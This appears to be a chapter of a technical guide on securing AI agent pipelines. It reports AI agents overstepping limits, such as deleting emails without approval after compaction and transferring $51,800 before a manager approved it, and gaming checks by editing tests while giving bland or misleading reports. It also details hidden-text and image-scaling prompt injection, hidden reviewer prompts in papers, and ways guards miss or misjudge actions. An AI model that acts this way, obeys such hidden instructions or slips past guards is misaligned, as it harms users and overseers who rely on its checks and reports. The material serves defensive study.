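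*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) studied images designed to change their content when a program shrinks them. It traced the weakness to resizing methods that give weight to only a few of the original pixels, and proposed either using a method that takes every pixel into account, such as averaging over areas, or filtering the image first. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported the same problem in several AI products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. These products gave the model a shrunken image that could contain text the user hadn't seen. Trail of Bits recommended limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image the model receives.

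Averaging pixels during resizing makes a hidden picture much harder to construct, but it can still blur a crack or a small digit on a receipt until nobody can make it out. The check should therefore run on the resized image, and the harness should send the model those same pixels. The image must also be within the provider's size limit, or the provider may shrink it again. Saving the image in a format that discards detail, such as JPEG, also changes the pixels, so the harness should do that before the check.

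## Comparing what people see in a document with what the model reads

When an employee of the online shop opens a supplier's PDF, they see the page as a viewer draws it, but the model in the shop's agent usually reads text that a program called an *extractor* has produced from the file. Employees rarely see this text, so they can approve a document without knowing what the agent will read in it.

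### Representations of one document

A PDF stores each character as a numeric code, and the font supplies a shape for every code. A separate table maps the codes to Unicode characters so that people can search and copy the text. Viewers display the shapes, while most extractors read the table. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the table to match the shapes. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) instead recognises letters in an image of the page, so it starts from what a person sees, but it misreads some letters.

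Office files leave even more to the software. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet cell that contains 1,000,000 and is formatted to display figures in thousands. Excel shows $1,000, but six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested returned 1,000,000. Across ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Li found 19 kinds of content hidden in the normal view that at least one extractor read, and 12 kinds of visible content that at least one dropped. PowerPoint extractors mostly added hidden content, such as speaker notes, while Word extractors mostly dropped visible content, such as footers and footnotes.

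Li then gave files with such differences to four chat assistants and four coding agents, and all eight used the extractor's reading without comment for at least one type of file. The spreadsheet format affected all four chat assistants in every trial. This result shows that the model's reading differed from what a person sees, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong. If the sheet's heading says "in thousands", the $1,000 a person sees and the 1,000,000 the model reads are the same amount.

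A web page starts as HTML source code. The browser turns this into a tree of elements, the *document object model* (DOM), which scripts can change. From the DOM, the browser draws the page and builds an *accessibility tree*, which lists headings, buttons, links and their labels for screen readers and similar software.

| Representation | Who or what usually reads it |
|---|---|
| Drawn page or screenshot | People, agents that work from images |
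| Text from an extractor | Filters, search indexes, most chat assistants and coding agents |
| OCR output | Software for scanned documents, some detectors of hidden text |
| HTML or DOM | Web crawlers, some browser agents |
| Accessibility tree | Screen readers, many browser agents |

What an agent can read on a web page depends on whether it uses screenshots or the DOM. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button, while one that reads the DOM may find the button without scrolling. The DOM can also contain text that the browser never draws, as in Guo and Wei's test of social media pages.

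Accessibility trees are much shorter than HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field that took over 100 lines of HTML took a few lines in the tree. But the tree may not show that one element covers another, so an agent can click a button behind an open dialog. Software often edits the tree too. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a framework for web agents, removes unlabelled wrapper elements, which can turn grouped content into one flat list. A page with separate prices for shops and for the public might then become a list that doesn't show which prices apply to whom.

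*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, uses screenshots by default because they work in any application. For web pages, *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did better with HTML than with accessibility trees, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. Builders who act on this finding will give their best models more text that people can't see on the page.

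### Following a passage through retrieval

The shop's agent can't read every supplier's documents each time a customer asks a question, so a *retrieval pipeline* finds the relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Suppose the shop adds a supplier's care guide for a teapot.

1. Fetch: a program downloads the guide and keeps a copy. If an employee reviews the supplier's live page a week later, the approval may apply to a newer version than the one in the pipeline. ("Keeping an approval tied to the action that runs" discusses pages that change.)
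2. Extract: an extractor converts the copy to text. A filter that scanned the original file with a different extractor has not checked this text.
3. Split: the pipeline divides the text into passages. "Safe on all hobs" may end up in one passage and "except induction hobs" in the next. A filter that reads passages separately can also miss an instruction that runs across the boundary.
4. Index: the pipeline stores the passages so that it can search them by meaning. Old passages may stay in the index after the supplier changes the guide.
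5. Retrieve: a search selects the passages that best match the question. They may come from several documents that nobody has read together.
6. Insert: the harness adds the passages to the prompt. Some harnesses use the search result only to locate a page, then extract that page again to provide more context. If the second extractor differs from the first, the model receives text that the filter never saw.

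Liu and Ming showed that the choice of extractor matters by giving one PDF to seven LangChain document loaders. The page displayed a short code, but the file also contained a few hidden characters. Four loaders returned the code with all the hidden characters at the end, one returned only some of them, one put them in front, and one left them out. If the shop screened the file with the loader that left them out and indexed it with one of the four that added them all at the end, the filter would approve the right code and the agent would read a wrong one.

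The same problem can arise inside a provider's service, where the builder can't choose the extractor. Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services with 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text differed from the page. Each service answered from the extracted text for 12 to 21 of these kinds, counting any kind for which this happened at least once. The same 15 kinds affected three Anthropic models of different strength, which suggests that the service's extractor matters more than the model.

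None of the 25 affected Gemini's web chat in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did when Liu and Ming put them at the end of 120-page documents. Google's service probably reads short documents as images and switches to text extraction for long ones. Users received no notice of the change. A builder who tests a service only with short files therefore learns little about how it handles long ones.

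The fix resembles the shared parse for tool calls. The pipeline can extract a document once, check the resulting text, and store a hash (a short fingerprint of the bytes) with each approved passage. The harness then inserts only passages whose hashes match, and the pipeline repeats the check whenever the document or extractor changes. The harness should also check the assembled prompt, because passages that are harmless separately can become harmful when step 5 combines them.

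A check on extracted text can't distinguish visible words from hidden ones. A PDF records the colour, size and position of its text, and extraction often discards this information. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) gave only the extracted text to PromptGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, which detected 25.2% of the PDFs with hidden instructions. A pipeline therefore needs to inspect the file before extraction as well as the text afterwards.

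### Hidden text in academic papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. According to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025), the authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The authors hid the text by making it white or very small, which takes little skill. A screen recording in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows white text appearing when a reader selects it with the cursor.

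*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 arXiv papers containing hidden prompts. Ten had instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three gave the model a list of strengths to emphasise and minor weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint servers but considers 18 a lower bound, because authors could have removed the prompts before posting their papers. The search also relied on known phrases.

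The authors' institutions disagreed about whether this was wrong. The Decoder reports that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called it unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin finds that defence unconvincing because an instruction meant to catch such reviewers could have been neutral, but these all favoured the authors.

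It isn't clear how much the authors gained. Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, found similar text in papers they had already accepted for 2025. *Prompt injection in peer review*, a personal blog post and so a weak source for the conference's rules, reports that ICML's policy forbids such text and allows the organisers to reject the papers.

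The organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI without permission. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program chose two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to people, to include both in the review. The chance of choosing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by accident. A related method presented at the Peer Review Congress has a mathematically proven limit on the risk of false accusations.

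ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each flagged review. The organisers then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each paper had broken the rule. Many more reviewers may have broken it, since anyone who found the instruction or rewrote the model's answer could escape detection. In earlier tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, though Agarwal and colleagues note that this may depend on how a model reads the PDF. A model given only images of the pages would not have received the hidden instruction.

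NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word, which made some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper, blaming its authors for the text, but withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. He and others object that such traps damage trust between organisers and reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there strongly supported it.

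A detector could also make Auer's mistake. Software that rejected every paper with hidden instructions would have rejected every ICML 2026 submission, whatever the authors had done. To avoid this, a journal or conference should screen the authors' files before adding anything to them, and keep the originals.

### Detecting the difference

Lin recommends that journals compare a manuscript's extracted text with OCR of the same pages. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages:

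1. It divides the extracted text into blocks and records where each one is on the page.
2. It looks in each block for phrases similar in meaning to ten typical instructions to an AI system.
3. If a block looks suspicious, it draws that part of the page and runs OCR on the image.
4. It lists the words that the extractor found but OCR did not, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious phrase.

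The second step saves time and prevents most false alarms, because an OCR error matters only if it falls near something that looks like an instruction. The third step works however the author hid the text. PhantomLint found the instructions in all 26 documents that Murray constructed and in all 113 real ones, which included CVs, preprints and theses. It correctly ignored six documents whose instructions were visible.

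| Detector | What it examines | Hidden text found | Flags on ordinary documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | Extracted text, then OCR of suspicious blocks | 113 of 113 real documents | 3 of 3,257 accepted ICML 2025 papers |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector | PDF structure and extracted text | 971 of 973 generated PDFs | 78 of 1,946 generated PDFs |
| Liu and Ming's scanner | PDF structure | All 25 kinds in its own test set | Up to 1.5% of web PDFs and 6.8% of academic papers for one group of rules |

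PhantomLint's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for common instructions, some of which were also on PhantomLint's list. The ICML papers provide better evidence on false alarms, but they don't show how much the tool misses, since nobody knew which of them, if any, still contained hidden text.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and used most of them to train a classifier that doesn't rely on OCR. Their accuracy figures imply that nearly all of the 78 false alarms involved harmless files made to resemble the ones with injected text, so ordinary PDFs may cause fewer. The classifier was much less reliable with unfamiliar ways of hiding text. For one method absent from its training data, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse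 than guessing.

Speed also matters if a pipeline processes thousands of files. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. On Liu and Ming's machine, rendering a paper and running OCR on it took over 20 seconds, while their scanner took less than 0.3. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer comparison, not to block them. Most of its flags on academic papers concerned fonts with missing character tables, and all 30 that they inspected were harmless. A scanner built around known methods can miss a new one, so it makes sense to run OCR on a random sample of the unflagged files too.

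### A worked comparison

Suppose the shop extracts 1,000 words from a supplier's warranty and runs OCR on the same pages. A program lines up the two texts and matches 960 words. OCR has misread another 25, for example by turning "glaze" into "g1aze". The remaining 15 words aren't visible on the pages.

The mismatches add up to 40 words, or 4%. If the shop accepts up to 5%, the document passes, and 15 words are enough for a false promise such as "The supplier replaces broken items free of charge for five years after the purchase date." If the shop accepts only 1%, it will also reject a clean document with 25 OCR errors.

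Checking where the mismatches occur works better. A misread word still has ink on the page and usually resembles the extracted word. The 15 hidden words have no ink or are the same colour as the background, and they are next to each other if they form a sentence. If OCR misread 2.5% of words at random, the chance of five errors in a row starting at any given word would be about one in 100 million. The shop could flag any run of five or more missing words, though it would still get some false alarms because real OCR errors cluster. PhantomLint's three false alarms came from non-English letters and a block of very small type.

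A rule that flags only runs of mismatched words would miss a single hidden "not". Allowing for spelling differences can also hide a real change. In one of Li's test documents, a hidden prefix turned "authorized" into "unauthorized" in the extracted text, and a lenient comparison might treat the difference as an OCR error. Amounts, dates and words that reverse a meaning need an exact match, and an employee should look at the page when any of them differ.

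The comparison also has to check that the text visible on the page was extracted, which PhantomLint's does not. If the warranty's footer excludes damage in transit and the extractor drops the footer, every extracted word can match the page while the agent misses the exclusion. The comparison has to check word order too. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors in Li's study returned the text boxes on a test slide in a different order from how a person would read them, so a program that only counted matching words would have found nothing wrong.

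### Hidden text with a legitimate purpose

Much hidden text is useful. Image descriptions tell blind readers what a picture shows, and screen-reader labels name buttons that other people recognise by an icon. Scanning software often places invisible text over a scanned page so that people can search it. In Li's sample of 2,229 public Office files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents contained hidden text. Users would soon switch off a filter that rejected every file with text of these kinds.

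Comparing the extracted text with the visible page works for scanned documents, because the invisible OCR text matches the words in the scan, apart from OCR errors. Image descriptions have no matching text on the page, but deleting them could remove the only information a text-based model receives about a picture. An employee who is blind may also review the document with a screen reader, and would then rely on the description instead of the visible page.

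PhantomLint flags only hidden text that resembles an instruction, so it allows image descriptions but would probably miss the false five-year warranty. Li's defence, Prism, instead uses the file's formatting rules to reconstruct what an Office program would show, and gives the model only that text. For the spreadsheet, the model would receive $1,000, the same figure the employee sees. Most of this work takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't settle what is visible, Prism renders the document in several programs. However, Prism leaves out speaker notes, so the model couldn't summarise them for a user who asked.

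Reading every page as an image keeps hidden text from reaching the model. But it also loses image descriptions, can introduce recognition errors, and, by Li's estimate, costs roughly 100 times as much as text extraction. The service must also process every document this way, including long ones.

For most pipelines, it seems best to keep visible and hidden text in separate fields. The harness can then take amounts, dates and account numbers only from the visible field, and show the reviewer any hidden text before giving it to the model. Labelling a passage as hidden doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in it, as StruQ's results showed, so the harness should leave out hidden text the task doesn't need.

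The same approach also works for agents that use websites. If a button reads "Continue" on the screen but "Place order" in the accessibility tree, the harness can ask the employee before the agent clicks it. An icon labelled "Close" in the tree has no visible words that could conflict with the label, so the agent can use it without asking.

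## Judging an action by a model or from a summary

A program can check that a refund is below 10,000 yen, but it can't tell whether an employee who wrote "tidy up the exports folder" wanted last year's files deleted. Many builders give such questions to a second language model, often called a *guard*, which reads the proposed action and returns a verdict. Like any other check, a guard works from its own representation of the action, so it can diverge from the executor.

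### What a guard receives

Since August 2026, Anthropic has turned on a guard by default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The guard doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, it receives a fixed set of rules, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It first outputs a single yes-or-no token and is biased towards blocking. If the result is to block, the guard processes the same input again, with step-by-step reasoning before the final decision.

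The harness removes the agent's own messages and all tool results from the guard's input, so the agent can't persuade the guard to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page can't reach the guard directly. But the guard also loses context. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 that the user never named, the guard can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but it allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

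Anthropic has since given the guard some of the missing context. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the guard is now told whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code to it. The command can be the same in both cases, so its text alone doesn't show which one applies. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for computer-use agents that also receives the current state of the interface. This state shows the guard what a click would do, but it also exposes the guard to any text on the screen.

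Even a guard that receives the whole action may process it differently from the main model. The two models may use different tokenisers, so a word that is one token for the main model may be several tokens for the guard. *Broken-Token* (2025) notes that tokenisation affects how a model interprets a prompt, and that unusual tokenisation can make a model behave unpredictably.

Small guards also tend to have short input limits. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, while the main model may accept hundreds of thousands. If the harness truncates longer text, the guard can approve a document after processing only its first page. Meta recommends splitting the text and scanning every segment. The segments should overlap so that an instruction isn't split between them.

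### One action in four forms

Developers usually test guards on JSON tool calls, but coding agents do most of their work by writing shell commands or Python. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether a guard's verdict depends on which of these the agent uses. In the online shop, one refund could take these forms:

| Form | The action |
|---|---|
| JSON | `refund` with `{"order": "4417", "amount": 5000}` |
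| Python | `refund(order="4417", amount=5000)` |
| Shell | `refund --order 4417 --amount 5000` |
| Prose | "I will now pay back 5000 on order 4417." |

The researchers took 1,938 steps from two benchmarks, 864 of them unsafe. In AgentDojo, the danger comes from instructions hidden in a tool's output, and in AgentHarm the user asks for something harmful. A program rewrote each call in Python and in shell form, then accepted each rewrite only if parsing it recovered exactly the original tool and arguments. The request, the history and the correct verdict stayed the same, so a changed verdict could come only from the new form or from chance.

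The researchers used two placebos to measure the effect of unimportant changes. One added a space after the action. The other left the action unchanged and added a Python tool's description to the tool list, because the Python version also needed that description. They subtracted the placebo's rate of changed verdicts from each result.

They report full results for eleven guards, counting Gemini 3.8 Flash twice because it ran both with and without the user's request. The table gives the AgentDojo results for the ten guards that received the request. The last three columns show changes from the JSON form, in percentage points.

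| Guard | Harmless actions blocked, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in harmful actions caught, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
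| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised guards, trained to judge agents' actions. Four of them blocked harmless actions far more often in shell form. The error rates of the two frontier models, Claude and Gemini, changed by no more than 3.4 points on either benchmark.

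Most of the damage was wrongful refusal, which doesn't make a check unsound in the sense defined at the start. But AgentDoG would block about 93% of harmless actions in shell form, and a builder would soon switch it off. TS-Guard also became worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, as its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds) fell from 0.903 to 0.829. The shell form raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate by 37.8 points even on its home benchmark, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain this.

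StepGuard comes from the same research group as TS-Guard, and its results barely changed. Its developers trained it on different actions in the same context, which might have taught it to attend to what an action does. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared only five specialised guards, so they can't tell which property made the difference.

Prose had the smallest effect of the rewritten forms, at no more than three points above the placebo for any guard that could read it. Four of the specialised guards couldn't read prose because they expect a record with a tool name and arguments. The prose results are less certain than the others because Gemini wrote the sentences and language models checked them, as no parser can recover a call from an English sentence.

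A forty-line parser removed the effect for the Python and shell forms by turning each one back into the original JSON call before it reached the guard, which then returned its usual verdict. Like the shared parse, this fix works by construction, but it depends on every command being reversible, as the researchers' commands were. Most of the shell calls that Mak and colleagues recorded contained variables, pipes or similar features, so a builder could restore only a small share of real commands this way.

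The study has other limits. The researchers ran each guard once per form and tried only one style of Python and one of shell. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron normally judge whole sessions or plans, and they did poorly even on the JSON calls, so their results are better evidence of instability than of quality. A builder should still measure a guard on commands from the agent it will supervise, because its score on JSON calls may not carry over.

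### When the guard reads the agent's reasons

Each step in the study began with a "thought" in which the agent explained what it was about to do. Removing the thoughts changed the verdicts of most guards that normally received them, but not in the same direction. On AgentDojo, Claude blocked a share of harmless actions that was 3.2 percentage points lower and caught no fewer harmful ones, because the thoughts there often repeated the injected instruction. AgentDoG blocked a share of harmless actions that was 11.9 points higher.

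When Gemini acted as the guard on AgentHarm without seeing the user's request, removing the agent's thought as well lowered the share of harmful actions it caught by 4.4 points. When Gemini had the request, removing the thought did not lower that share. Without the request, it was apparently inferring the action's purpose from the agent's explanation, although this control covered only one model.

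Anthropic's tests gave a compatible result. Its guard became worse at catching unauthorised actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. It caught the most when given only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The user's own words are therefore the better source of intent where the harness can supply them.

An agent's explanation can also differ from the action that follows. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent setting a file's permissions. The agent reasoned that giving every user full access was insecure, recommended restricting access to the owner, and then gave every user full access. A check of the reasoning alone would have approved a setting that the agent never applied.

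*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's explanation as a claim to test. Its harness blocks a shell command unless the agent declares the type of action, such as collecting information or changing files, and gives a reason. After the command runs, the harness compares the declared type with the files that changed.

They tried this on programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Two open models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and in 44 of those the agent disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons. Checking declarations against the changed files proved a declaration false in only three runs, all among those 44, partly because the agents mostly edited files with tools for which the harness, rather than the agent, assigns the type. The method therefore relied almost entirely on the agents' candour, and a less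 candid agent could give a bland reason instead. In one of the five undisclosed runs, an agent altered a test and said only that the test was incorrect.

### Two file operations with the same summary

Suppose the shop lets its agent move files to the trash, from which anyone can restore them, but requires a manager's approval for permanent deletion. Asked to tidy the exports folder, the agent might propose either of these calls:

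```
{"action": "move_to_trash", "path": "/exports/2024"}
{"action": "delete_permanently", "path": "/exports/2024"}
```

A model could fairly summarise both as "Clear out the 2024 exports," but the policy allows only the first. A check that reads only the summary has to allow both or block both, and a stronger model wouldn't help. The confirmation window that omitted the currency had the same problem.

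"Move the 2024 exports to the trash" would fix this pair. But if the shop later forbids removing files that the tax office may ask for, the check will depend on whether the folder holds invoices, which the new sentence doesn't mention. Adding words helps, but a short sentence can't distinguish every possible action. An agent choosing which of 1,000 files to delete has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections, while a 40-character sentence, at eight bits per character, has at most 2³²⁰ forms. On average, at least 2⁶⁸⁰ selections must share each sentence.

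A check rarely needs that much information, because a policy rarely depends on the full selection. If the rule is that the agent may delete nothing outside `/exports/2024`, a program can compare all 1,000 paths with the folder's name and report "yes" or "no", which takes one bit. But somebody who writes the summary before knowing the rule may leave out what the check needs.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation formally, as a game that mathematicians call *one-way communication*. One player sees all the information and writes a message of limited length. The other receives the message and a question that the writer hasn't seen, and can't ask for more information. The paper proves that the shortest summary from which a reader can answer a set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would suffice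 in the game. Known lower limits on the length of such messages therefore apply to summaries, whichever model writes them.

They also tested Anthropic's service for condensing an agent's history. They gave it 15,000 items and explained that the result would be used only to check whether a given item had been among them. The answers were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a simple data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, made far fewer errors. The test is harsh, since few people would expect a prose summary to preserve 15,000 items, but checking an account against a long blocklist requires this kind of recall.

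Agents also write summaries of their own work, and developers often review those instead of the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model trying to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

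The first figure probably understates what the reports cover, because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as one. Reports are also supposed to omit routine reads. The more serious problem is that the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer can't use them to tell which sessions need a closer look. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent did.

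### What agents lose when they condense their history

A model accepts a limited amount of text at once, so a harness regularly replaces a long session with a summary, which is called *compaction*. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and two runs may keep different information. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) says that nobody can detect errors in a summary from the summary alone.

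Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how compaction affects instructions that limit how an agent does its task. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to." Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness condensed it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30 of them.

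The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and two of those had deletions, out of 30 sessions with deletions overall. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The loss of that one sentence therefore explains much of the harm but not all of it. Some summaries had also changed the task to deleting emails.

The team then built a larger test, ConPACT, which put 15 such constraints into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. Several systems condensed these, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still there. On average, 17% survived. The one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. Marking an instruction as important helped somewhat. Many of the long sessions were separate conversations joined together, which may have made the constraints easier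 to lose. But results were also poor on 126 constraints that people had written in actual software projects, where no system kept more than 28.6%.

The most effective repair stored the constraints separately from the summary. A small model read only the user's messages, copied out any constraints, and appended the list to the summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers per question, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends extracting constraints before any untrusted text enters the session, so that a hostile web page can't alter the list. A program can check identifiers such as order numbers by comparing the text before and after compaction.

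A guard that reads the condensed history has the same problem as the agent, because that history includes the user's request to delete emails but omits the instruction to wait. The harness should therefore also give the guard the stored constraints, in the user's original words.

### Sorting by summary, deciding on the full action

Nobody can read everything. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a fresh summary of an 800,000-token session for a single question would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes. People also get tired. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, a dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt during a coding session. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it, while the guard blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered more than 50 prompts, only about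 5% refused.

These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own files. Still, the testers approved the command with its text in front of them, so showing people the full action every time isn't a solution. Summaries may get more attention. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

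A pipeline can keep the convenience of summaries if it never lets one approve an action:

1. The harness parses the call once and looks up what the policy needs, such as the contents of a folder or whether a repository is public.
2. A program applies the exact rules to the full call and denies whatever they forbid.
3. A summary sorts the remaining actions by urgency and sends each to a suitable reviewer. It can lead to a stricter review but not to an approval.
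4. A guard or a person decides on the full action, with the user's original constraints beside it. "Keeping an approval tied to the action that runs" covers what the person's screen should show.
5. The harness stores the summary with a pointer to the complete record and a hash of it, as Shah and Kathrotia propose, so that an investigator can go back to what happened.

In the exports example, a program can write the summary for step 3 from the call itself: "1,000 files, permanent deletion, all inside /exports/2024." This summary keeps the distinctions that the shop's current policy makes, and the reviewer can open the list of files it summarizes.

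The fourth step takes less time than it seems to. Both stages of Claude Code's guard receive the same input, and the first is faster because it reasons less. In Anthropic's test, the first stage flagged only 8.5% of ordinary calls for the slower second stage. Very long actions, such as a script of several thousand lines, may exceed a small guard's input limit. The harness should then use a model that can read the whole action, or refuse to run it.

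## Keeping an approval tied to the action that runs

Even after a person reads an action in full and approves it, the agent can do something else. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, describes a case that involved no attacker. A Gemini agent got a manager's approval to release $43,650 from a reserve. It then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800, requested approval for that amount, and transferred it while the request was still pending. The manager approved the second request about three minutes later, but the attempt scored zero because the task required approval before the transfer.

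Nothing connected the agent's approval to the payment that the tool made. *Binding* an approval means making it valid for only one exact action. If the tool had required an approval bound to this transfer, it would have refused to send $51,800 until the manager had answered.

### One file write, step by step

Suppose the online shop's agent has to shorten the return period from 30 days to 14, and a manager has to approve the change. The agent calls a tool with the path `policies/returns.txt` and the new text. That path is a *symbolic link*, a file-system entry that points to another file. A developer created the link so that the shop and the company's wholesale site would publish the same policy.

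1. Resolve every name. The harness makes the path absolute and follows the link, which leads to `/srv/shared/returns.txt`. It fills in the tool's default mode, "replace", and computes a hash of the file's current text.
2. Build the canonical action. The harness puts the resolved values into one record, using the canonical JSON from "Parsing structured tool calls once".
3. Show that action. A program draws the approval screen from the record, with the file's real location, the old text and the new text. The manager can see that the file belongs to both sites.
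4. Bind the approval to it. The harness stores the record and saves the manager's answer with the record's hash, an ID for this request and an expiry time.
5. Compare again at the moment of use. The harness resolves the path and hashes the file a second time. It also confirms that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used or withdrawn it.
6. Run the stored action. The harness writes the text in the stored record, ignoring anything the agent has sent since, and marks the approval as used.

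The record looks like this, with line breaks added and the hash shortened:

```
{
  "content": "Return items within 14 days.",
  "mode": "replace",
  "old_sha256": "5e1c...",
  "operation": "write_file",
  "path": "/srv/shared/returns.txt",
  "requested_as": "policies/returns.txt"
}
```

The hash of the old text is a *precondition*, a fact that must still be true when the action runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a similar record for publishing a make-up quiz. The record lists the student, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions, and it requires that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

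| Change while the request waits | What the harness finds in step 5 |
|---|---|
| The agent resends the call with "7 days" | The new call's hash doesn't match the approval |
| A colleague adds a line about broken items | The file's hash no longer matches `old_sha256` |
| A developer points the link at a new file | `policies/returns.txt` no longer leads to `path` |
| The manager withdraws the approval | No valid approval exists |

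The colleague's edit is the easiest of these to miss because the path and the new text match what the manager approved. The write would still delete a line the manager never saw.

Steps 5 and 6 have to be *atomic*, meaning nothing else can happen between them. If the harness checks a path and then opens the file by name, the link can change in between. The harness can instead open the file once, check the open file and write to it without looking up the path again, while holding a lock that other programs respect. For a database, the harness can do the check and the write in one transaction.

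The ID in step 4 prevents a simpler mistake, which is applying a person's answer to a request they never saw. This can happen in some harnesses because they keep a single slot for the "current request". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a design in which each request has its own ID, and the harness rejects an answer if the ID is unknown or the request has already been answered. In this design, the harness also shows its own warning before the agent's description.

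Builders also have to decide what happens to an approval when the tool fails. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, uses up a one-time approval before the tool starts and doesn't restore it after a failure. A harness often can't tell whether a failed call took effect, so a second attempt might repeat the action, though the rule seems strict when the action only involves a text file.

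### Showing the real action

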